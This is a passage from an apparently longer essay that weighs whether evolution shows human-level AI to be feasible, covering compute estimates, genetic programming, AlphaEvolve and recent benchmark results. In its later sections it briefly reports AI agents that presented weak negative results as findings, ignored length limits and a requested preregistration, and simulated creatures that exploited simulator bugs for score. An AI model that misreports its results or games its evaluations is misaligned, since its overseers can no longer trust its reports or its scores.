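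Winfield, a roboticist, was arguing against the hope that AI could be created mostly by artificial evolution. When he wrote, the most complex robot controllers yet evolved had about 100 artificial neurons. Evolving one might take 100 candidates, 1,000 generations and ten hours on a workstation, using about 9 million joules. The energy needed for any such run is the number of generations, times the number of candidates, times the energy needed to test one. Winfield estimated that testing a creature with as many connections as a human brain would take 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy, and probably more, because complicated behaviour takes longer to test. He thought that the creatures would also have to evolve alongside other species. These are sensible reasons to expect that a run would need a lot of energy, but his figure is an extrapolation from 100 neurons to 86 billion, not a measurement.

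### Luck and the remaining gap

If evolution was lucky, all these totals are too low, but running one simulated planet for longer may make up for the bad odds with less computation than simulating many planets. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented on Erdil's post that one long computation is much more useful than many short ones side by side. A programmer can keep a simulated planet going past the point when a real planet's star would get too bright for life.

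Erdil used the hard-steps model to work out how much a longer run would help. Suppose there are ten hard steps and only one planet in 10^20 completes them in time. The chance of success rises with the tenth power of the time, so running one planet 100 times as long multiplies it by 100^10, or 10^20, which gives a roughly even chance. Allowing for luck then multiplies the compute required by 100. With only one hard step, though, the factor is the full 10^20. A longer run also wouldn't help if evolution on that planet had reached a dead end. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise Erdil's view as anything from no increase to an increase by a factor of a million, so the anchor could be as high as 10^47 FLOP.

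Even without any allowance for luck, the anchor is far more computation than anyone has used to train an AI model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, one of the highest published estimates. The anchor is about 200 trillion times larger. Companies have trained newer models since then, often without disclosing the computation, but the anchor would still be about 20 trillion times larger than a run ten times the size of Grok 4's.

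On Cotra's assumptions, the world's animals perform as much computation every 50 seconds as it took to train Grok 4. Ahuja and Schmidt made a similar comparison with the older GPT-4, and found it hard to take the huge totals seriously when AI had come so far with so little computation. Very little evolution happens in 50 seconds, so a FLOP used in training plainly doesn't achieve the same thing as a FLOP in a worm. The anchor estimates the computation needed for one crude method, in which a programmer simulates nearly every nervous system that ever existed and waits for intelligence to evolve. As a claim about that method, premise 3″ is false for any date that "before long" could reasonably mean, unless a cleverer search can avoid most of the computation.

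The estimate could still be useful as an upper bound. If a crude rerun of evolution would produce human-level AI with 10^41 FLOP, then the most efficient method can't need more computation than that, even if nobody ever attempts the rerun. Sempere found this persuasive in principle, since he thought that using as much computation as evolution did would very probably produce something as intelligent as people. But he objected that Cotra had underestimated how much computation evolution used.

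But 10^41 FLOP is an upper bound only if evolution wasn't lucky, simulating the environment takes little compute, and coarse models of neurons are good enough. Someone who doubts any of these can reasonably put the bound millions of times higher. Even a sound upper bound doesn't show how much less compute the best method might need. Someone who expects human-level AI to take 10^28 FLOP and someone who expects it to take 10^40 can both accept the same bound.

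## Whether engineers can search better than natural selection

Premise 3′ is the claim that if evolution reliably produces human intelligence, engineers won't find it extremely difficult to build. This doesn't depend on anyone rerunning evolution. Defending the premise by assuming that researchers will succeed would be circular, so we need another way to compare engineers with natural selection.

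Natural selection seems easy to improve on. An entry about the evolutionary argument on the online forum LessWrong quotes a description of evolution as a "morally blind, fickle, and tightly shackled tinkerer". Shulman and Bostrom listed specific inefficiencies in evolution that they thought an engineer could avoid fairly easily.

### The handicaps

Natural selection favours whatever traits leave more surviving offspring, and for most organisms this hasn't meant greater intelligence. Bacteria, for example, have thrived for billions of years without brains. An engineer, by contrast, can score every candidate for reasoning and discard the ones that reason badly.

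Much of the selection in our ancestry was also for traits that a computer doesn't need. Cells had to evolve a chemical system for storing and releasing energy, whereas a computer can run on mains electricity. Immune systems and parasites keep evolving against each other, so an improvement on one side cancels an improvement on the other. Biologists call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. A simulation of evolution would include parasites only if a programmer added them.

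Even where intelligence helps an animal, its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In a dangerous environment, an animal that will probably be eaten at the age of two gains little from an ability that takes five years of learning to become useful. An engineer can pay for the extra energy and keep every candidate alive until it has finished learning.

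Natural selection also has no record of past failures. A mutation that stops an embryo's heart from forming will keep appearing, even though it was just as lethal a million years ago. Similar mutations often have similar effects, but natural selection can't use this to predict which new ones will fail. A programmer can record the changes that ruin a candidate and avoid those changes and others like them.

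Finally, evolution can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a very different design would be better. In the human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in the retina, which creates a blind spot. In octopus eyes, the fibres run behind the cells. An engineer could redesign the human eye the same way. An engineer running a genetic algorithm could let some of the worse candidates survive for a while in case they lead to better ones, or set a series of gradually harder tests so that each small step towards intelligence raises the score.

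Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding these inefficiencies could plausibly reduce the computation needed to rerun evolution by many orders of magnitude. They had no good basis for saying how many, and wrote that the reduction could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude".

These figures lead to very different conclusions. With the very simple model of a neuron, a straightforward rerun of evolution takes about 3 × 10^44 FLOP. Reducing that by 5 orders of magnitude leaves about six trillion times the computation that went into Grok 4, and reducing it by 10 leaves about 60 million times as much. Reducing it by 25 leaves 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which the K computer could have performed in under an hour.

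The fixes on the list probably couldn't reduce the computation needed by 25 orders of magnitude by themselves. By 2012, programmers had been running genetic algorithms without metabolism or parasites for decades. If that had been enough, somebody with a supercomputer could have quickly evolved human-level AI. Either the reduction is smaller, or most of it depends on something programmers didn't have, such as a good test of intelligence.

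Such a test may be hard to design, because a search tends to produce whatever the test rewards. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk by Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist who evolves neural networks. He described BotPrize, a competition to design video-game opponents that play like people. Researchers easily evolved programs that played successfully, but the programs didn't seem human until the researchers imposed realistic limits on their accuracy and reaction times. An engineer who scores candidates on abstract puzzles could similarly end up with a program that solves puzzles very well but can do little else.

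Some of the apparent waste may also have been useful. Hannun lists arms races between predators and prey as a possible reason organisms became more complex, and Miikkulainen found that competition between virtual creatures helped produce animal-like behaviour. Shulman and Bostrom's example of waste was the race between immune systems and parasites, which seems less relevant to brains. But some biologists think parasites are the reason sexual reproduction persists, and Hannun suggests that sex may be essential for evolution to explore new designs safely. An engineer who removes everything that looks irrelevant could therefore remove something the search needed.

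### The advantages

Natural selection had advantages that engineers can't easily match. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution had a physically realistic world that nobody had to program. No animal could survive by exploiting a programming error. Simulated creatures sometimes earn high scores by exploiting mistakes in the simulator's physics, using tricks that would be useless to a real robot.

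Natural selection also tests an enormous number of organisms in parallel. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software*, cites an estimate that all living things together contain about 5 × 10^37 base pairs of DNA. If cells read all of it at once, at 30 base pairs per second, they would read about 10^22 base pairs for every arithmetic operation performed by Tianhe-2, a leading supercomputer. This greatly exaggerates the amount of search, since reading a gene isn't the same as testing a new one, but no laboratory can test designs on anything near nature's scale.

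Yampolskiy quotes another estimate that there have been about 10^12 generations since life began, which is fewer than the steps a mobile phone's processor performs in an hour. Engineers can therefore hope to match evolution in the number of generations if each test is quick, but not in the number of candidates per generation.

Evolution could also continue for a hundred million years without progress towards a brain, whereas a research laboratory with nothing to show after ten years will probably close.

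Even with these advantages, natural selection can't have succeeded through the number of creatures alone. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Even the larger figure is a negligible fraction of the number of possible genomes. Unless evolution was extraordinarily lucky, small changes must often have led towards better designs.

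This supports premise 3′ without assuming that AI researchers are brilliant, because engineers can also make small changes and keep the ones that help. But evolution searched among genomes, which living cells turn into bodies, while engineers search among programs. A series of small improvements may therefore be possible in one search and not in the other.

### Wings, wheels and growing bodies

Premise 3′ would be more convincing if engineers generally managed, before long, to do whatever evolution does reliably. Flight fits this pattern. Hannun notes that flight evolved independently in insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs, and that designing aeroplanes from the principles of aeronautics was still the better approach.

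Engineers can also reach some designs that natural selection can't, because the unfinished stages of their work don't need to be useful. A wheel is simple to design, but half a wheel is unlikely to help an animal, and according to Hannun the wheel probably evolved only once, in the rotating tail that bacteria use to swim.

One exception to the pattern is growth from a single part, as when an animal grows from an egg. Engineers still can't build a machine that does this, even though Hannun cites evidence that multicellular life evolved independently at least 25 times, so it can't be very hard for evolution. Engineers have had little reason to try, but they also lack parts that can divide, as the cells evolution started with already could. This is some reason to doubt premise 3′, because neurons might have been a similarly helpful starting material for intelligence.

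The evidence from perception and movement is mixed. In 1988 Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Millhouse and colleagues reported in 2021 that this contrast had proved surprisingly persistent, despite considerable progress. Moravec argued that the contrast exists because animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. If he was right, engineers struggle most to match the abilities that have been evolving longest, which suggests that they can't easily find a substitute for natural selection's long search.

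Hannun thinks human-like intelligence is hard to design directly and doesn't evolve often, which makes it unlike both flight and the wheel. He considers it an open question whether designing it or evolving it is easier. He points out that researchers, like evolution, can get stuck, because they follow trends and may keep improving a popular kind of model when a different kind would eventually work better.

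### Programs that evolve

Artificial evolution is the most direct test of what happens when people keep natural selection's method but remove its handicaps. In the 1990s, the computer scientist John Koza established genetic programming, a genetic algorithm whose candidates are computer programs. He claimed in 1994 that it could search the space of all possible programs for one that solves a given problem. In 2010, he described a run that produced two patentable inventions. It took 28.8 days on a 1,000-node computer, more than eight times as long as his group's average run.

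In a 2018 review of attempts to evolve software, Yampolskiy found that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted software as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. The apparent successes either optimized particular solutions or solved toy problems that a person could solve in a few lines of code.

One of his examples is AI Programmer, a system whose developers said it could generate complete programs. It took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and the program also contained stray characters and unmatched brackets. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations.

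Selection achieved more than Yampolskiy implies when he suggests that "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a more honest title for the paper. Using only 26 letters and a space, there are about 2 × 10^24 possible strings as long as "I love all humans". Even with a million candidates in each generation, the system would have tried only about 6 × 10^12 programs. It could succeed with so few because a partly correct output can earn a partial score. But the programmer has to know the answer already to score outputs that way. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone could write a fitness function for something like an operating system without asking people to try out the candidates, which would make each generation extremely slow.

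He also concluded, mostly from indirect evidence, that longer runs bring diminishing returns. He reasoned that if results kept improving, scientists would keep the programs running, and educated people would have heard of the most complex digital organism, as they have of the chess computer Deep Blue. He also quoted a review that found no evolved program with more than two nested loops (sets of repeated instructions, one inside another). Measurements of how results change with running time would have been more persuasive. Koza's longest run also seems to have been unusually productive.

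To explain artificial evolution's poor record, Yampolskiy points to a shortage of computing power and to the nature of software. The shortage may be temporary. He notes that artificial neurons date from 1943 and that artificial neural networks remained far behind natural ones until about 2010, when more data and computing power, better engineering and a few new ideas made them work. Artificial evolution could have a similar history.

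Evolution may work badly on software because a single wrong character can stop a program from working, so there may be no path of small improvements to follow. Yampolskiy hesitates over this explanation because he thinks it would also cast doubt on Darwin's theory, since animals are solutions to problems in their environment just as programs are solutions to problems in computing. But most single-letter changes to DNA do little or no harm. Genomes tolerate small changes much better than ordinary computer code does, so evolution could work well on them even if it works badly on code.

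In 2012, Chalmers had been more impressed by the early results. Awret notes that the AI researcher Drew McDermott disagreed with Chalmers about how far the method could be extended. Chalmers and Yampolskiy were partly using different standards. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI, so he needed only some early progress, while Yampolskiy was asking why evolution hadn't already replaced programmers. The record up to 2018 is compatible with both views, but it offers little support for the expectation that removing natural selection's handicaps would be enough.

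Mind Matters (2020) quotes a *Science* report on a more recent program that started with 100 candidate algorithms, each a random combination of mathematical operations. The program tested them on simple tasks, such as telling pictures of cats from pictures of trucks, and went through thousands of candidates. It rediscovered several classic machine-learning techniques, including neural networks. One of its developers admitted that the results were simple compared with the most advanced algorithms. Still, this is probably closer to evolving something non-trivial from scratch than anything Yampolskiy described, although people chose both the operations and the tests.

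At the 2021 workshop, the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest reported substantial success in using evolution to improve existing software and neural networks, though this doesn't meet Yampolskiy's condition of starting from scratch. She also listed features of biological evolution that artificial evolution still lacked or used too little, including genetic drift, coevolution and the ability to produce new things indefinitely. The same year, Hannun wrote that evolutionary methods had brought only limited improvements to the best machine learning, and that human designers usually did better. In some more recent systems, a language model suggests the changes, so the search is no longer blind.

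Engineers also have a method of search that natural selection never had. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large number of numerical settings, and a slight change to one usually changes the behaviour only slightly, which avoids much of the trouble with ordinary code. Engineers can therefore use calculus to work out how a small change to each setting would affect the score, and a program can then adjust all the settings together in a helpful direction. Calculating this for a million settings takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. A blind search would have to change settings at random and test the results.

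Gradient descent seems to be the best reason for thinking that engineers can search more efficiently than evolution, because its advantage comes from the method itself and doesn't depend on optimism about researchers. But the method needs a score that changes smoothly, and it improves a network whose general design somebody has already chosen, while evolution had to find the design of the brain as well.

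### Too complex to repeat?

According to Awret, Plotnitsky doubted that we could reproduce evolution's complexity in time, and also held that nobody can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. The second objection is a more serious problem for copying a brain than for learning from evolution. Natural selection can build up only effects that recur from one generation to the next. Tiny physical details that differ unpredictably between parent and offspring can't be part of the design that selection improved, so a search for a similar design shouldn't need to reproduce them exactly.

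Chalmers replies that engineers need only a process "relevantly similar" to evolution. This is true but not very informative, because any process that produces an intelligent system would qualify. His reply leaves open whether evolving intelligence requires more complexity than we can reproduce within centuries, though he would be surprised if it did.

### A claimed proof that learning can't work

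Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the computation needed to solve it grows so quickly with the size of the problem that it soon becomes impractical. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys". If the proof works, it seriously undermines premise 3′.

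They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any method of machine learning. Each item in her data pairs a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that does a little better than guessing:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation drawn at random from the same source as the data, and *A*(*s*) is what the program does in it. *B*ₛ is the set of human-like responses to that situation, *B* is the set of all possible responses, and *n* measures the size of the situation. If 10 out of 1,000 possible responses are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by the margin ε. The margin can be small, but it mustn't shrink too fast as situations become larger. Dr Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. These demands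 are modest, so it would be surprising if nobody could meet them.

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which is known to be intractable on standard assumptions. We are given examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and promised that either a short, efficient program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to decide which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could run it on these examples and check whether the resulting program did better than chance. That would solve an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she can't have such a method.

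Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified a gap in the proof, which requires the learning method to cope with examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Dr Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes they respond to have the regular structure of natural images. A method could succeed on data like this but fail on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

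Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to a different task. If we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the mathematics stays the same. The proof would then show that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which programs have already learned to do. It would even show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

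A defender of the proof might look for some human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms, such as those used in cryptography, produce results that are practically impossible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do complicated calculations on paper, and the data could include their working. Nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret, random key, but this wouldn't be an interesting failure of AI. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour can be learned, only that the proof doesn't show that it can't. This seems right, and it means the published proof does little to weaken premise 3′.

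Evolution provides another reason for suspicion. If no efficient process could arrive at human-level cognition, natural selection couldn't have done so either, except by extraordinary luck. Van Rooij and colleagues can't easily reply that what brains do can't be computed, because they also argue that computational theories of cognition can be productive. But their theorem doesn't rule out every efficient process, and natural selection can fall outside it in several ways.

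Natural selection didn't have to match examples of human behaviour, because there were no humans to imitate, and any change that left more offspring counted as a success. Engineers can avoid this requirement too, at least in principle, because human-level AI has to perform as well as people do but needn't respond as a person would. For example, a machine's proof of a theorem can be valid even if it uses a method no mathematician would think of.

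Natural selection also worked in a world where objects persist when nobody is looking at them and similar causes usually have similar effects, so brains could evolve with built-in tendencies that suited it. Computer scientists call a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others its inductive bias. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, summarises a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias is an assumption of this kind. Children learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, presumably because they inherit a suitable inductive bias.

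An intractable problem can also be solvable at a particular size, because intractability describes how quickly the required computation grows as the problem gets larger. Evolution had to produce brains of only about our size, and it had the resources of a planet. This argument is less encouraging for engineers, because a search that was feasible for evolution may still require far more computation than they have.

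Natural selection could also have succeeded by luck, as a thief may open a safe with the first combination he tries. Such luck wouldn't help engineers, but premise 2′ already excludes extraordinary luck. Someone who accepts that premise should expect evolution's success to have depended on the structure of the world, the freedom to reach intelligence by any route, or an enormous amount of search. Engineers share the first two advantages. To do without the third, they need to find an inductive bias about as good as the one children inherit. Guerzhoy says we may never find one, but he knows of no proof that we can't.

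## Whether today's AI systems confirm the argument

Today's most capable AI systems get much of their inductive bias from human writing. A company starts with a neural network whose settings are random and uses gradient descent to make it better at predicting the next word in trillions of words of text. The company then trains it further, for example by rewarding correct answers. Natural selection worked without any such text, and nobody has produced a comparable system by rerunning natural selection.

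If one of today's AI systems reached human level, the conclusion of the evolutionary argument would be true, but the argument could still be a bad one, just as a horoscope can correctly predict rain without being a reliable way to forecast it. To judge the reasoning, we have to look at the premises.

### Success on a small budget

A single language model can write software, translate a letter and explain a proof. Engineers achieved this with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution is supposed to have used, about one part in 200 trillion for Grok 4. Broad competence now appears not to require a search on evolution's scale, though one could reasonably have suspected otherwise before these systems existed. This supports premise 3′, the claim that what evolution does reliably isn't extremely difficult for engineers, but not premise 3″, which is about rerunning evolution.

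The effect on premise 2′, that intelligence was non-hard to evolve, is less direct. Under the invented values used earlier, engineers have an 80% chance of succeeding if intelligence was non-hard to evolve and a 20% chance if it was hard. Someone who gave premise 2′ a 50% probability and then saw engineers succeed completely should raise it to 80%. But the 20% may be too low, because engineers can draw on everything humans have written even if evolution needed extreme luck to produce intelligence. If this raises their chance of success in the hard case to 70%, the same observation raises the probability of premise 2′ only from 50% to about 53%.

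Building AI doesn't seem to have made Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, confident of premise 2′. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked him whether his work had made him more or less surprised that evolution found intelligence. Karpathy was still surprised. His intuition was that intelligence would be fairly rare among a thousand planets like Earth, though he took clever ravens as a slight sign that it had arisen more than once.

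### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy also gave the best-known version of the objection that AI borrows evolution's results. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have built in most of that ability. Engineers train networks to imitate what people have put on the internet instead of running an evolutionary process, and Karpathy says the results are more like "ghosts or spirits" than animals. He calls this first stage of training "crappy evolution" because it gives a network starting knowledge and ability, roughly as evolution does for an animal.

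On this view, comparing the computing totals is misleading, because a network can learn to reason, plan and cooperate from the many examples in human text. That takes far less computing than evolving these abilities without examples.

Training does more than copy text, though. Patel worked out that one version of Meta's Llama 3 model, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), can store only about 0.07 bits per token in its settings. That is far too little to hold the text, so the model must have learned general patterns from it. Karpathy thinks that training gives a network both knowledge and something closer to intelligence, such as the ability to pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt. He suspects that the knowledge hinders the network, and would like to remove it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

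Patel objected that evolution gives us a way of acquiring knowledge, not really the knowledge itself. He allowed that training on text might do something similar if it makes a network better at learning. That would be closer to what evolution did than memorising facts would be, but the network would still have acquired this ability from text written by people who could already learn.

The borrowing objection seems right about the difficulty of the search. We can't infer how hard intelligence is to find without any examples of it from the cost of training a language model. But the objection weakens the claim that engineers can build human-level AI much less, because engineers do have examples. Engineers on any planet will be evolved creatures with a culture and probably written records, and premise 3′ allows them to use those records.

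### Learning without human examples

Engineers have sometimes trained AI systems without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. It became stronger than the best earlier programs.

AlphaZero was also extremely narrow. A network trained on Go couldn't play chess, let alone hold a conversation. The programmers supplied exact rules, which let the program work out the result of any move, and every game had a clear result. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports that Karpathy is sceptical of AlphaZero as a precedent for this reason. Most human activities lack exact rules and clear results.

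In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on a project called Universe, which tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse by learning from rewards. He told Patel that an agent trying actions at random earns rewards too rarely to learn, however much computing power it uses. Researchers now train agents for the same kind of work by starting from a language model. This is some of the most direct evidence for the borrowing objection, because this kind of task became manageable only after agents were built on human text. The comparison isn't controlled, though, since computers and training methods also improved in the meantime.

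### Evolution with a language model

Some recent systems keep natural selection's cycle of variation and selection but use a language model to make the changes. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. A programmer supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator that scores programs.
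2. AlphaEvolve takes programs from its database and puts them into prompts for language models, which propose changes to the code.
3. It compiles and scores the new programs, and adds the best of the correct ones to the database.
4. It repeats the process with the enlarged database.

If the database filled up with near-copies of one good program, the search could stop finding better ones. AlphaEvolve can avoid this by keeping several separate populations, called islands, or by keeping the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

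*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop as mimicking natural selection, with the language model "mutating" the better programs and the evaluator acting as the fitness function. But these mutations aren't blind. The model has learned from a great deal of human code and its prompt describes the problem, so it tends to propose changes that a competent programmer might try.

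The method also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced an open-source successor that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. These results can't be compared directly with those of a blind search such as AI Programmer, because the tasks are too different and AlphaEvolve starts from an already written program. Running the same loop with random edits in place of the language model would better measure the model's contribution.

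People also do a lot of the steering. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve is good evidence that engineers can search more efficiently than natural selection, at least when a program can score the answers. It gives little support to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because it relies on a capable language model to suggest the mutations, and building such a model already achieves much of what rerunning evolution was supposed to achieve.

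### How near the systems are

Shulman and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI requires a system to match people in virtually all domains. The industry usually uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), but Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning has become looser since it was a technical term. OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

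The strongest evidence for OpenAI's side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% on another harness that preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations.

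The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but it seems fair to let a model keep its train of thought between moves, since people keep theirs. When allowed to do so, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's launch-day count. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the exact percentage may not be reliable.

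Other companies soon reported similar results. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, all in November 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts scores from either harness, so these scores don't necessarily show an improvement on Astra's 62.7%.

These scores weaken one form of the borrowing objection. In 2025 Karpathy said that agents were poor at going beyond what exists on the internet. The games are meant to be unfamiliar, and Astra handled them by inventing a compact notation for the rules and objects in each one. It may well have learned from human text how to take notes and use symbols, but it could evidently apply those skills in situations that nobody had described to it.

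ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. A model can also do well on one such test and badly on another. In the same results, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

Models have done much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

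The agents chose research directions much like the human authors', then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. They also spent less than half their budget for the model and ignored the papers' length limits.

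Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew a machine had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model probably didn't cause them. But both models are older than those of autumn 2026.

Writing a publishable machine-learning paper is a demanding test, since the average person couldn't do it either. Chalmers's definition requires only the intelligence of an average human, so rejection by experts is weak evidence that a system falls short of it. But some of the failures were at things most office workers can do, such as keeping to a page limit and noticing that they have half their budget left.

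Newer models seem to have narrowed the gap. In the One Useful Thing post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved problem in entrepreneurship research and write a paper about it. The model found that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, with no comparable rise in later business activity. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a similar habit. The model also didn't preregister the study (file its plan publicly in advance), although Mollick had asked it to.

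He called the model "almost" AGI, but he defined AGI more narrowly than Shulman and Bostrom do, as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs. He also told the model to launch a business and was impressed by its plan, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether it could run a business.

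OpenAI's own figures are similarly mixed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that on a test of finding and using figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. It got more than a third wrong at least once, so an employer couldn't count on a correct answer to those questions every time. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also rates it as the first model it has released to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

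On 1 December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). Outsiders couldn't yet test those models.

These results put the best systems close to human level on many tasks that people do at a computer, and above it on some, but the systems don't meet Shulman and Bostrom's definition. The remaining weaknesses include judging when work is good enough and abandoning an approach that isn't working. These weaknesses fit the borrowing objection quite well, because people publish finished papers far more often than abandoned ones. But it is only a guess that missing records cause the weaknesses, and further training might remove them.

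### What cleaner evidence would look like

The borrowing objection would be much weaker if a system became broadly competent without human data. Suppose engineers put a general-purpose learner into a rich simulated world, with no text or human demonstrations. If it learned to plan, make tools, communicate and solve kinds of problems that nobody had rewarded it for solving, human writing couldn't explain its abilities. Its success would also be stronger evidence for premise 2′ than the success of today's systems, because such success would be much more surprising if intelligence were nearly impossible to find.

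Sutton (2019), a pioneer of learning from rewards, had a similar goal for AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, he wanted agents that can discover as people can, "not which contain what we have discovered". He thought building in human discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works. Someone trying to learn about evolution from language models has the same difficulty.

It isn't clear how much of human intelligence comes from learning by reward. Karpathy thinks people use it mostly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replies that people use it for intellectual tasks too. His reason is that this assumption helps him predict what they will do. If Karpathy is right, an engineer who starts without human data would also need a substitute for what evolution builds into a newborn brain.

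A more modest experiment would have language models teach each other. Karpathy suggested to Patel that one model could set increasingly hard problems for another, much as AlphaZero improved by playing itself, or that models could write books for each other. As of October 2025, he had seen no convincing example of either. Success would be weaker evidence than success from scratch, because the models would have started from human text. But if they developed a body of knowledge well beyond what they had read, they would have repeated part of what our ancestors did when they began a culture without anyone to teach them.

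Neither experiment would remove human help completely, because people would still design the learner and its world. That wouldn't matter much, since the evolutionary argument relies on engineers using foresight. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because the simulated world might have been too simple or the run too short. Companies have little commercial reason to try either experiment while training on human text works so well. Karpathy told Patel that he wants to build useful things, and that "we're not going to do evolution, because I don't know how to do that."

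## What the argument implies about dates

Knowing that something is feasible doesn't give us a date. A crewed landing on one of Saturn's moons is probably feasible, but nobody could work out the year from that. Similarly, if evolution reached human intelligence without extraordinary luck, engineers can probably reach it eventually, but any date has to come from a further assumption about hardware, software or money.

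### Where the early dates came from

Shulman and Bostrom credit both Moravec and Chalmers with the claim that evolution shows human-level AI to be feasible within this century. This goes further than Chalmers's argument, whose premises allow for human-level AI taking centuries. Separately, Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but that he thought the probability of its arriving before 2100 was over one-half.

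Someone could accept Chalmers's premises and still think 2100 far too early. His dates seem to come from his impression of the field. He thought hardware trends were a poor guide because researchers lacked the right algorithms, and that most neuroscientists considered predictions based on brain emulation too optimistic.

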